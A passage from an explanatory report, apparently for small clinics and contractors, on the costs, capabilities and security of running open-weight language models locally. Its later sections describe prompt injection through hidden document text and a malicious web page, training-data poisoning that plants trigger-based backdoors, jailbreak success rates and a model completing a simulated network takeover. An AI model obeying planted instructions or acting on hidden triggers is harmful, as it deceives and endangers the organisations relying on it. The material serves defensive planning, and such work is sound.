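| Total | | $2,875 |

More than half of the cost is somebody's time, so cheaper GPUs would not change the result much.

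We assume the hosted model costs $3 per million tokens. This is close to the price of GPT-5.2 at launch, when OpenAI charged $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. Those prices average $2.98 with nine input tokens for every output token, the mix Tunguz uses in his price comparison. Newer models and government versions may cost more.

The server therefore breaks even at about 958 million tokens a month ($2,875 ÷ $3 per million). Whether the company reaches that depends almost entirely on how its staff use the model:

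| Use | Tokens per month | Hosted cost | Own server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat: 30 people × 50,000 tokens × 22 days | 33 million | $99 | $2,875 |
| Agents: 30 people × one 3-million-token task × 22 days | 1,980 million | $5,940 | $2,875 |

For chat, the company's own server costs 29 times as much as the hosted service, so a company that buys one pays about $2,800 a month for privacy and control. For agents, the server in theory saves about $3,000 a month. Agents use many tokens because they reread the files and their own earlier steps each time they act.

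The break-even point is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change | Break-even per month |
| --- | --- |
| None | 958 million tokens |
| Hosted service also needs 5 hours of administration | 825 million |
| Company buys a second server as a spare | 1,329 million |
| Own server needs 40 hours of administration | 1,492 million |
| Hosted price averages $1 per million | 2,875 million |

The price change is quite likely for agents, because much of what an agent reads is repeated, and providers often give large discounts on text already in their prompt cache. At an average of $1, the hosted service would cost $1,980 a month for the agent work, and the server would no longer save money. The company should therefore use the average price on a real bill, since list prices can be misleading.

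Hosted open-weight models can be cheaper still. According to Tunguz, the median open-weight frontier model costs about 15% less than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, costs about 90% less. But the contractor can get these prices for work involving CUI only if a host with the required certification offers them.

Renting avoids the initial $40,000. If a certified cloud charged $4 an hour for each of two suitable GPUs, running them all month would cost $5,840. Running them only during 176 working hours would cost $1,408. Adding the same 20 hours of administration would bring that to $3,008, almost the same as owning the server. The company would have to make sure the GPUs were available every morning and that the cloud kept no CUI on a disk after the machine shut down.

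### Whether the server could keep up

The savings on agent work depend on the server being able to process 1,980 million tokens a month. Over 22 eight-hour days, that is 3,125 tokens a second. With the same mix of input and output, the server would have to read about 2,800 tokens and write about 310 every second.

This looks feasible for gpt-oss-120b, which uses about 5 billion of its parameters for each token. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so reading 3,125 tokens a second would need about 32 trillion operations a second, plus extra for long texts. A modern workstation GPU can do hundreds of trillions a second. Writing is harder because the model produces each answer one token at a time, but a GPU can work on many answers at once. If 15 agents were running at the same time, each would need to write only about 21 tokens a second.

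Demand will be above the average at busy hours, and if all 30 people start a task at nine in the morning, everyone waits. Letting agents run overnight would reduce the required average to about 1,040 tokens a second. Overnight running suits jobs like checking a large program, but not an engineer who needs an answer before a meeting. The company can test whether the GPUs are fast enough before it buys them by renting the same ones for a day and running 30 typical tasks, with invented drawings instead of CUI.

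A weaker model may also need more tokens for the same task. *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, found that Inkling 2 Small wrote about 150,000 tokens per task, against about 31,000 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its medium setting. If the local model needed twice as many tokens as the hosted one, the server would have to process 6,250 a second to do the work covered by the same hosted bill. Failed attempts cost even more, because an engineer has to notice them and redo the work.

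### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

The gap varies with the task. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates an average lag of four months, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven for understanding photographs of furniture assembly, which is probably the closest test to a machinist's work with drawings.

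The gap between the best open-weight and closed models grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public, scored 46. The models did not change when the index did, so the new tests must explain much of the increase. Most of the index now uses private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily train for, so the 12-point gap is the better guide to how the models would handle a company's own unpublished work.

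Even so, a lag of a few months may not matter for drafting reports or routine programming. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid growth.

These comparisons overstate how well a self-run model would perform for the small contractor, though, because a $40,000 server cannot run the largest models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched the best closed models of up to a year earlier. If that still holds, the company would be choosing between a current hosted model and one roughly as good as last year's best.

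### Licences and the country of origin

A model's licence and usage policy determine whether a company may use its downloaded weights for military work. Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, has an Apache 2.0 licence, as does gpt-oss-120b. This licence allows commercial use and modification and doesn't exclude defence. Other developers add conditions. Meta's usage policy for its Llama models prohibited military uses, and in 2024 Meta announced an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. The company should keep a copy of the licence with the exact version it downloads, since later versions may have different terms.

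The developer's nationality is a bigger obstacle. Kimi, Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek, which include the strongest open-weight models, all come from Chinese companies. Running one on a local server does not send prompts to China, but the annual defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 restricts AI from DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer and other developers with ties to China. The restriction appears to cover contractors' work for the department as well as its own systems. A small contractor should assume it cannot use a Chinese model on a defence contract unless its contracting officer says otherwise in writing. A version that an American company has renamed or trained further has the same origin, so the contractor should ask its software vendors which model they started from.

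Excluding Chinese models widens the capability gap considerably. In early November, Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 2 Small 31 points, 27 fewer than Claude Opus 5.5 had scored in October. That would have made it the best open-weight model from outside China, but Thinking Machines had not yet released the weights. The model tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's faster models. It beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the medium setting on one coding test, 25% to 11%, but lost on another, 13% to 30%. Amazon's Ergo may now be a better choice for American contractors, if its licence permits the work and it fits on the server.

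### Duties that move to the buyer

If the company runs its own model, it doesn't have to check a model provider's certificate, retention terms or data locations, but it must itself do the work that the certificate would have covered.

| Task | Certified hosted service | Rented private server | Own server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check a cloud supplier's FedRAMP status | Company | Company, if the host is a cloud provider | Not needed for the model |
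| Guard the machine and dispose of its disks | Provider | Usually the host | Company |
| Update the software that runs the model | Provider | Company | Company |
| Record who used the model and for what | Provider and company | Company | Company |
| Control accounts, laptops and office network | Company | Company | Company |
| Assess its own systems and affirm compliance | Company | Company | Company |

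Several of these tasks are harder than they look. NIST SP 800-171 requires government-validated encryption wherever encryption protects CUI, and the free software commonly used to run open-weight models may not include it. Updates have also become more urgent, so an administrator who visits once a month would be too slow. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

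Adding the server can also force a new assessment. Before installing it, the company has to analyse its effect on security, work out where CUI will flow and discuss the change with the senior official who signs the yearly affirmation. That official decides whether the change needs a reassessment and bears the legal risk of a wrong decision. In the defence department's own example, a company that merges unassessed Windows computers into an assessed Linux system must be assessed again. Many model servers run Linux, so an office that has only assessed Windows machines would probably need a new assessment too.

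The company can limit the work by putting the server and a few workstations in an enclave, a separate part of the network for CUI. The enclave needs something like a firewall to block other traffic, because encryption alone does not separate it from the rest of the network. Staff elsewhere in the building could use the enclave through a virtual desktop, which shows them the screen of a computer running inside it. Their own machines can stay outside the assessment if the virtual desktop sends them only the screen image and blocks copying, saving and printing.

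If the company pays an outside firm to manage its computers, that firm's services become part of the assessment, even if the firm never receives CUI. Many companies with 30 employees have no full-time administrator, so this will often apply. An outside administrator who understands both GPUs and defence rules may also cost more than the $80 an hour assumed above.

This company would do best to start with a certified hosted service and record its use for about three months. If staff mostly chat with the model, the company has no financial reason to buy a server. If agents use more than a billion tokens a month, it can rerun 50 finished tasks on an open-weight model rented in a cloud that meets the FedRAMP requirement. It should buy the server only if the cheaper model completes nearly all of them and somebody has time for maintenance. The hosted account would still be useful for tasks that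 the local model fails and for days when the server is down.

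## What an isolated open-weight model protects against

The contractor's own server makes financial sense only for heavy agent work, but many organisations want to run their own model mainly for security. The protection they get depends on the threat and on whether the server has an outside connection. In the table, a connected local model runs on an internet-connected server in the organisation's building.

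| Threat | Hosted model | Connected local model | Air-gapped model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider keeps the prompts | Depends on the contract | Removed, unless some software sends them out | Removed |
| Provider withdraws the model | Possible | Removed | Removed |
| Outsider watches encrypted traffic | Can reveal topics | Only if staff connect from outside | Removed |
| Backdoor in the weights | Possible | Possible | Possible, but it cannot send data out |
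| Strangers find the server | Provider guards it | A common mistake | Removed |
| Flaw in the software that runs the model | Provider repairs it | Organisation repairs it | Organisation repairs it, with less urgency |
| Malicious instructions in a document | Possible | Possible | Possible, but they cannot send data out |
| Dishonest employee | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### Retention, withdrawal and eavesdropping

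When an organisation runs an open-weight model itself, no provider holds its prompts, but a careless setting on a connected server can still leak them. Ollama, a free program for running models, lists cloud models alongside local ones, though the cloud models run on Ollama's computers. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 79% of the openly reachable Ollama servers in a November scan listed at least one cloud model. If a clinic's server is signed in to an Ollama account, a doctor who picks the wrong model sends the patient's letter outside the clinic. An administrator can turn the cloud models off with one setting.

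A downloaded copy also keeps working if its developer withdraws the model, and nobody can switch it off remotely, as Google can with Gemini on a connected server.

Isolation also protects against eavesdropping on encrypted traffic. Hosted models usually send an answer a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words, but a longer piece of text still makes a longer packet, and an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can see the size and timing of every packet.

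In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether this pattern reveals a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and asked 28 hosted models each version 100 times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions per model. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings and tested them on versions of the question held back from training.

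The researchers projected the results to a case in which one conversation in 10,000 concerns money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier would catch a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms, and for eight of them it would catch half. The projection goes further than the data support, because 11,716 questions are too few to measure such low false-alarm rates. If a classifier that caught a fifth of the conversations also wrongly flagged just one unrelated conversation in 50,000, half its alarms would be false. An eavesdropper also has to choose the topic in advance and learns only whether a conversation is about it, though that could still hurt a bank whose lawyers have begun asking about a particular merger.

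Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had deployed protections by November 2025. OpenAI adds meaningless text of random length to each piece of an answer, and Microsoft adopted the same method. On one model that Microsoft hosts, the padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect.

Even an improvement of that size matters a great deal when the topic is rare. In the main test, when a classifier that scored 93.4% caught a tenth of the target conversations, almost 98% of its flags were wrong. This supports Microsoft's view that the padding removes the practical risk for now. McDonald and Bar Or also tried sending five tokens at a time and mixing in fake packets, but neither stopped the attack completely. Customers whose provider lacks such protections can ask for whole answers instead of a stream, or use a VPN.

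A local server keeps this traffic inside the building when staff work on site. When a doctor logs in from home, the same traffic pattern crosses the internet, and the clinic has to check whether its software adds padding.

### Backdoors in downloaded weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data, which means planting examples that link the trigger to the behaviour. Developers collect much of their data from public web pages, some of which anyone can edit.

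Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents needed to poison a model stayed roughly the same as models got larger. Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, while 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

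Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, but a real attacker would want something more useful. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

A small organisation may also introduce a backdoor itself if it fine-tunes a model on someone else's examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that checking those examples separately may not be enough. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German. Every request mentioned the name Michael. A copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German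 to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists provide a contrast, without which nothing in the training data separates the name from the task of writing numbers. Clean data produced the effect only when it was of the same kind as the poison. They found a similar effect with examples of cheating on tests, where adding clean data raised the rate of harmful answers under one particular instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%. A company could therefore buy a data set, train a test model on it, see nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor by mixing in its own records, so it needs to test the final model as well.

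An air gap stops a backdoored model from sending drawings to an attacker, but not from giving wrong answers. For example, the model could write a wrong cutting depth into a machine-tool program whenever a certain part number appears. Both groups of researchers planted their own backdoors, so their work does not measure how common such attacks are.

Tools for finding backdoors are improving but still have large gaps. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, looks for poisoned examples that the model has memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as gpt-oss-120b. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's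 premise on a different backdoor, concerning Harry Potter, and found that only one of 512 text samples from the model was related to the backdoor.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the models. Those models were small, and an attacker who knew the method could train a model to evade it. A scan that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that a large model has no backdoor.

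### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The most detailed government tests of open-weight models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than US models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material it was working on, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. When CAISI used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models.

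A newer Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested models as agents in a simulated office, with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. The test used four malicious tasks and, for each model, the most effective of 31 published attacks. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. This second test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, although it covered only one task and one place to hide instructions.

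GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks. The missing refusals matter little to a clinic that trusts its staff, and CAISI notes that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals anyway.

These evaluations warrant a critical reading, partly because CAISI's mission includes representing US interests abroad and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the DeepSeek evaluation also falls under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which requires federal tests of Chinese frontier models. Outsiders cannot repeat the office test because CAISI keeps it private. However, CAISI's favourable findings on GLM-5.2 make deliberate bias less likely.

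CAISI tested the US models through hosted services, with the developers' extra filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. The comparison is therefore useful to a buyer choosing between a hosted American model and a self-run Chinese one, but it doesn't show which model is more robust without filters. The GLM-5.2 report also includes no test for backdoors, so a buyer worried about a deliberately planted trigger learns almost nothing from it.

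Open-weight models can also help attackers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a corporate network with no defenders. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take over the network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models.

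### Open servers and unpatched software

The most likely failure of a connected local model is that someone leaves the server open to the internet, which is much simpler than a backdoor. According to Cornelißen, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on November 10, 2026. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), the list of models contained traces left by strangers. Germany had the most open servers, with 1,306.

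Other counts are far higher. In May, researchers estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed (ThaiCERT, *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances*, 2026). The difference probably reflects method more than any real decline. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted about 10,600 after excluding machines that offered suspiciously many services, which were probably decoys set up by researchers. Exposure of AI software in general is growing quickly. Censys counted 267,915 such servers in July 2026, up 63% in nine months (Hinton, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, 2026).

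By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but it doesn't require a login. Administrators who want colleagues to use the model often open it to the whole network. Ollama's example command for Docker, a common tool for packaging software, also makes the model reachable from other machines. Docker's traffic bypasses a widely used Linux firewall tool, so an administrator who blocks the connection with that tool may wrongly believe that the server is closed.

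Strangers find such servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that received their first malicious request within five hours and 426,832 requests in four weeks. Only about 6% of the addresses that contacted them asked a model to write anything, and most requests just checked what was on the servers. Some visitors want free computing power, but others want the organisation's data. On 55 of the servers in Rapid7's scan, the model names contained coded paths to password files and similar targets, although this doesn't prove that the attackers obtained the files.

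A login helps only if its key is secret. LiteLLM's prompt-routing software uses "sk-1234" as an example administrator key. The security company Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed installations accepted it, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234"* (2026).

Even a well-configured server needs updates. In May 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw in Ollama that let an outsider read the program's memory, including passwords and other users' conversations, with three requests. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) notes that a fix had been available since February 25. An office that updated monthly would already have had the fix when the flaw became public ten weeks later.

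vLLM, a program that larger installations use, had a different problem. Attackers could exhaust the server's memory without logging in, as Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reported in October. Criminals do exploit exposed AI systems. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe attacks in which they stole login details and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

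These attackers cannot reach an air-gapped server. It still needs the updates, because malware on a laptop or USB stick connected to the isolated network could exploit the same flaws.

### Documents, employees and logs

A language model processes instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow a command hidden in a document. Suppose a supplier sends the contractor a specification containing an instruction to report that the part needs no inspection. If the instruction is in white letters, the model will process it without an engineer seeing it. If the model can send email, a similar line could instruct it to forward the drawings. An air gap prevents the forwarding but not the false report, because the document comes in through the approved process.

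On a connected machine, a malicious web page can tamper with a local model. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how a page could trick the browser into treating the local model server as part of the page's own website. The page could then plant instructions that the model would keep following after the user closed the page. The server was not open to the internet, but the attack worked because the server required no login.

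Employees with valid accounts are a threat to all three kinds of model. A local model can increase that threat if the organisation connects it to a shared archive. A receptionist who would once have had to open hundreds of files could ask which patients have a certain diagnosis. The search has to return only files that the user has permission to open, and the model cannot enforce this by itself.

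The organisation also has to protect its own records of what people asked, which AI tools often leave in places people overlook. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Cisco's security researchers had collected from criminals' computers, where coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor had left them. A clinic's laptops may hold similar files containing patients' details.

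Such logs fall under the same rules as the original data. A clinic's logs contain protected health information, a contractor's contain controlled unclassified information, and European ones contain personal data. If an unauthorised person reads them, a European organisation may have to notify its regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach. Keeping no logs would avoid that risk, but the organisation could not then tell what an intruder or a dishonest employee had seen.

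### What the provider would have done

A provider monitors all of its customers for stolen accounts and misuse, but an organisation that runs its own model has to do this itself. Otherwise, if a thief uses a nurse's password at three in the morning, the clinic's server will respond as usual.

Providers can also fix a problem for all their customers at once. OpenAI's customers, for example, got the padding against eavesdropping without doing anything. An organisation that runs its own server has to install each fix itself. Flaws in the weights are harder to fix than flaws in the software, because the organisation can usually only wait for the developer's next version or restrict what the model may do.

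After a break-in, a small office has to run its own investigation. Cornelißen advises disconnecting the server first, then copying its logs and preferably its disk before deleting anything. The office should then replace every password and key that the server could read, and rebuild the machine from scratch. Most offices with 20 or 30 employees have no one who has done this before, so they should choose an outside security company in advance.

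The organisation also loses the provider's SOC 2 report or FedRAMP certification. These have weaknesses, but they mean an outsider has looked at the controls. A small organisation can replace part of that outside review by paying a tester to attack its server once a year.

### A minimum for a small organisation

A clinic that decides to run a connected local model for its visit notes should download the weights from the developer's official page, record the exact version, and compare the file's cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of its contents, with the published one. A match rules out tampering in transit, but not a backdoor introduced during training. The clinic should also choose a file format that stores only data and cannot run code when opened.

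The model should start with no tools. If it needs files to write summaries, the clinic can give it read-only access to one folder, but no email, web browsing or ability to run commands. The firewall should block the server's outgoing connections except to the addresses it needs for updates. This limits the damage from a backdoor, a malicious document or accidental use of a cloud model, so it is probably the most useful hour of work on the list.

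Staff should reach the model through a login page with individual accounts, and the model program should accept connections only from that page. The administrator can test this by trying to fetch the model list from a phone on mobile data. If the list appears, the server is open to outside connections. Even if it doesn't, the administrator still has to check other routes, such as IPv6 addresses and forgotten test servers.

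For each request, the clinic should log the user, the time, the model version and the files the model opened. It should store the full text only when a rule requires it or there is a clear need, and delete it on schedule. Someone has to read the logs every week, or they will help only after damage has been done.

The same person can check weekly for updates to the program that runs the model, the operating system and the login software, and install urgent ones the same day. For an air-gapped server, that person downloads the update on another computer, verifies it and transfers it on a dedicated drive. Either way, the clinic should keep the previous version in case the new one fails.

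Before the first real use, and after every change to the model or its software, the clinic should run about 50 of its past cases through the model and compare the results with what its clinicians wrote. It should also add a few documents with planted instructions to see whether the model follows them. These tests will catch a weak model or a faulty update, but they would find a hidden trigger only by luck, so a clinician still has to check each summary before it enters the record. If the clinic has nobody to do the weekly work, a hosted model under a suitable agreement is probably safer for its patients.
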